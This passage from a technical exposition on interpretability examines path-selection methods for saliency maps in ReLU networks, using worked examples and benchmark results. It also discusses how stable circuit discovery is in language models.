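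The two cancelling paths described earlier belong to their toy network, which gives a positive output for one class and a negative output for the other:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4), \quad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 + 2) - 1 .$$

At $(1, 4)$, $h_1$ is $3$, $h_2$ is $1$ and $y$ is $3$. The path through $h_1$ adds $3$ to the output and has gradient $(-1, 1)$. The path through $h_2$ subtracts $1$ and has gradient $(-1, -1)$. Lim and colleagues object that the full gradient, $(-2, 0)$, mixes evidence for both classes. They describe the second path as classifying the input as negative, but its linear model gives $0$ here, which is the border between the classes. With a width of one, the algorithm assigns importances of $0.95$ to $h_1$ and $0.27$ to $h_2$, and keeps only $h_1$.

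The reported gradient is then $(-1, 1)$, which wrongly implies that raising $x_2$ would raise the output. Raising $x_2$ would increase $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, and their effects on the output would cancel. The reported gradient is correct for the selected path but not for the whole network.

Lim and colleagues tested their maps on a VGG-16 network and ten ImageNet classes. The insertion test adds pixels in order of importance and the deletion test removes them in that order, so a good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

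| Map | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.822 | 0.255 |
| Gradient times input | 0.883 | 0.215 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| Selected paths | 0.936 | 0.179 |

The selected paths had the highest insertion score of the seven methods compared. They also improved both scores over gradient times input, which is the fairest comparison and uses all the active paths. On CIFAR-10, however, their deletion score was $0.239$, worse than the plain gradient's $0.198$. Both tests make large changes to the image, so a map can do well on them without being the derivative.

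Selecting paths can also split an explanation into parts. Lim and colleagues started from different units in the last hidden layer and obtained one map that highlighted a fox's eyes and another that highlighted its ear. When the network mistook a picture of a mantis for a prison, the map for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars.

### Critical pathways

One way to find the important units is to search for the smallest set that still gives the same output when all the others are removed. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) shows that this search can select units that were off in the original network. In the worked network at $(3,\ 2.9)$, for example, the unit $b_2$ is off because $u_2 = -5.9 + 0.3 + 2 = -3.6$. Removing $a_1$ takes away the $-5.9$, so $u_2$ becomes $2.3$ and $b_2$ switches on. An explanation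 that included $b_2$ would describe a unit that did not contribute to the original output.

To demonstrate the problem, they built a pruning method designed to find such solutions. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, about 69% of the units it kept in a VGG-16 had originally been off. For an existing method with its usual starting values, the share was about 8%.

They rank units instead by their contribution to the output, for example by

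$$\left| a_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} \right| ,$$

which is zero for a unit that is off. They keep the units with the highest contributions and hold all others constant at their current values, so that no gate changes. The gradient of this reduced network is their map, the "pathway gradient". When they removed the highlighted pixels and retrained the network, it did about as well as Grad-CAM at finding pixels that the network needs, and much better than the plain gradient.

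Khakzar and colleagues prove that the reduced network is linear in some ball around the input, and give this as a reason its gradient is stable. But the original ReLU network also has this property at almost every input. The proof gives no minimum size for the ball. It also keeps the selected units fixed, whereas in practice one would select them again for each new image.

### The strongest path

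Both selection methods choose units, and the paths follow from that choice. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, find the single strongest path directly, without listing all the paths. The distributive law that backpropagation relies on also holds for maxima, if the multiplier is positive:

$$w\,\max(a, b) = \max(wa,\ wb) .$$

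Replacing each sum in the backward pass with a maximum gives the highest value of any single path instead of the total over all paths. Multiplying by a negative weight turns the highest value into the lowest, so the program tracks both the highest and lowest values.

In the worked network at $(1,\ 0.95)$, the strongest path from $x_1$ has the value $4$, half of the full derivative of $8$. The paths from $x_2$ have the values $2$, $-1$, $-4$ and $-3$, which sum to a derivative of $-6$. The highest value, $2$, has the wrong sign. Ranking by absolute value would select the path with value $-4$, which at least has the right sign.

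They also measure how widely the gradient spreads over the paths. If $g_p$ is the value of path $p$ and $Z$ is the sum of all the absolute values, the path entropy is

$$-\sum_p \frac{|g_p|}{Z} \log \frac{|g_p|}{Z} .$$

This also takes only one backward pass, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Each step passes on two totals, one of the absolute values and one of each absolute value times its logarithm.

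For $x_1$, the entropy is $1.28$, the same as for about $3.6$ equally strong paths. At the swapped input $(0.95,\ 1)$, where $a_2$ is off, the entropy is $0.64$, the same as for about $1.9$ equally strong paths, and the strength of the strongest path falls from $4$ to $2$. In a ReLU network, the entropy and the strength of the strongest path depend only on the weights and the gates, so they jump at the same boundaries as the saliency map.

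Du and colleagues used the strongest path to study a small version of the language model BERT as it chose between singular and plural verbs. The strongest path for the subject of the sentence mostly followed skip connections until the last layer, where 76% of the gradient went through the attention keys. They had expected harder tasks to give higher path entropy, but their experiments contradicted this.

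### Selected paths in the worked network

The gradient is $(8, -6)$ at the input $(1,\ 0.95)$ and $(1, 1)$ at $(0.95,\ 1)$. Lim and colleagues' algorithm with a width of one keeps $b_1$ and then $a_1$ at both inputs, so the path gradient is $(2, 2)$ at both and the jump disappears. Keeping the two units with the highest contributions, as Khakzar and colleagues would, gives the same result.

Both methods multiply a unit's effect by its activation. The unit $a_2$ is barely on, so its contribution is small and the selection drops it. Units that are barely on are often the easiest for noise to switch off.

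But $(2, 2)$ is not the derivative at either input, and at $(1,\ 0.95)$ it has the wrong sign for $x_2$. In the full sum at that input, the paths from $x_2$ through $a_2$ contribute $-7$ and those through $a_1$ contribute $1$, so the derivative is negative. Dropping $a_2$ and $b_2$ leaves a single path from $x_2$, with the value $2$.

The selected map is also no better at predicting the effect of larger input changes. When one feature changes by $0.2$ in either direction from $(1,\ 0.95)$, the map's predictions have a mean squared error of $1.05$, compared with $0.64$ for the gradient and $0.37$ for the SmoothGrad map with $\sigma = 0.05$. Predicting no change in the output would give an error of $1.08$.

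With a width of two, the algorithm keeps every active unit at both inputs, so the map is correct again and jumps from $(8, -6)$ to $(1, 1)$ as before.

Cancellation matters more in larger networks. In an untrained version of the digit network, with half of the $500$ units in each layer on, each pixel has about 16 million active paths. Their weights have random signs, so the sum is typically less than a thousandth of what it would be if all the signs agreed. If one keeps a fifth of the active units in each layer, chosen without regard to their weights, 0.8% of the active paths remain, and their sum has a correlation of only about $0.09$ with the derivative. Trained weights are not random, and choosing units by their contribution should give a closer match, but the sum over a small set of paths can still be quite different from the full sum.

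Reporting only some paths removes many weak but consistent contributions. Satkiewicz and colleagues instead soften the gates, partly to keep those contributions visible.

### Is the selection itself stable?

Selection adds a switch of its own, because a unit is either kept or dropped. In the worked network, take the inputs $(2.99,\ 1)$ and $(3.01,\ 1)$. The algorithm with a width of one keeps $b_1$ at both, then compares the contributions of $a_1$ and $a_2$ through it:

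| Input | Through $a_1$ | Through $a_2$ | Unit kept | Selected gradient | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2.99,\ 1)$ | 7.98 | 7.96 | $a_1$ | (2, 2) | (8, −6) |
| $(3.01,\ 1)$ | 8.02 | 8.04 | $a_2$ | (4, −4) | (8, −6) |

No gate switches between these inputs, and the nearest boundary is almost $0.9$ away. The full gradient is constant, but the gradient from the selected paths changes by $6.3$. Selecting paths removes the instability near the line $x_1 = x_2$ but creates another along $x_1 = 3x_2$.

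It is unclear how often this happens in real networks. Lim and colleagues found that, in two late layers of their VGG-16, the algorithm selected certain units for most images of a class and rarely selected others. This is some evidence that the selection is consistent across different images of the same class, but adding noise to an image could still change the selection in earlier layers, where units respond to small details at particular positions.

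Research on language models gives more reason for doubt. A "circuit" in a language model is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour, and researchers often select it by scores that multiply a gradient by a change in activation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this selection on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Small changes, made by resampling or rephrasing the example prompts or varying the method's settings, produced very different circuits. Exact scores also varied strongly from one prompt to another, so approximate scoring was only part of the cause. Méloux and colleagues point out that the final choice of what to keep can turn small differences in score into large differences in the circuit, as happens to $a_1$ and $a_2$ above.

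Better scoring may make circuits more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits found with a revised score, CEAP, overlap across resampled data at least as much as those from a standard method, and often more, with comparable faithfulness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead leaves out components whose selection is unstable. The remaining circuit is provably stable under edits to the set of example images, and it was also smaller and more accurate than circuits from existing methods. Both results concern circuits drawn from many examples, so they do not show that the paths selected for one image would stay the same after a little noise.
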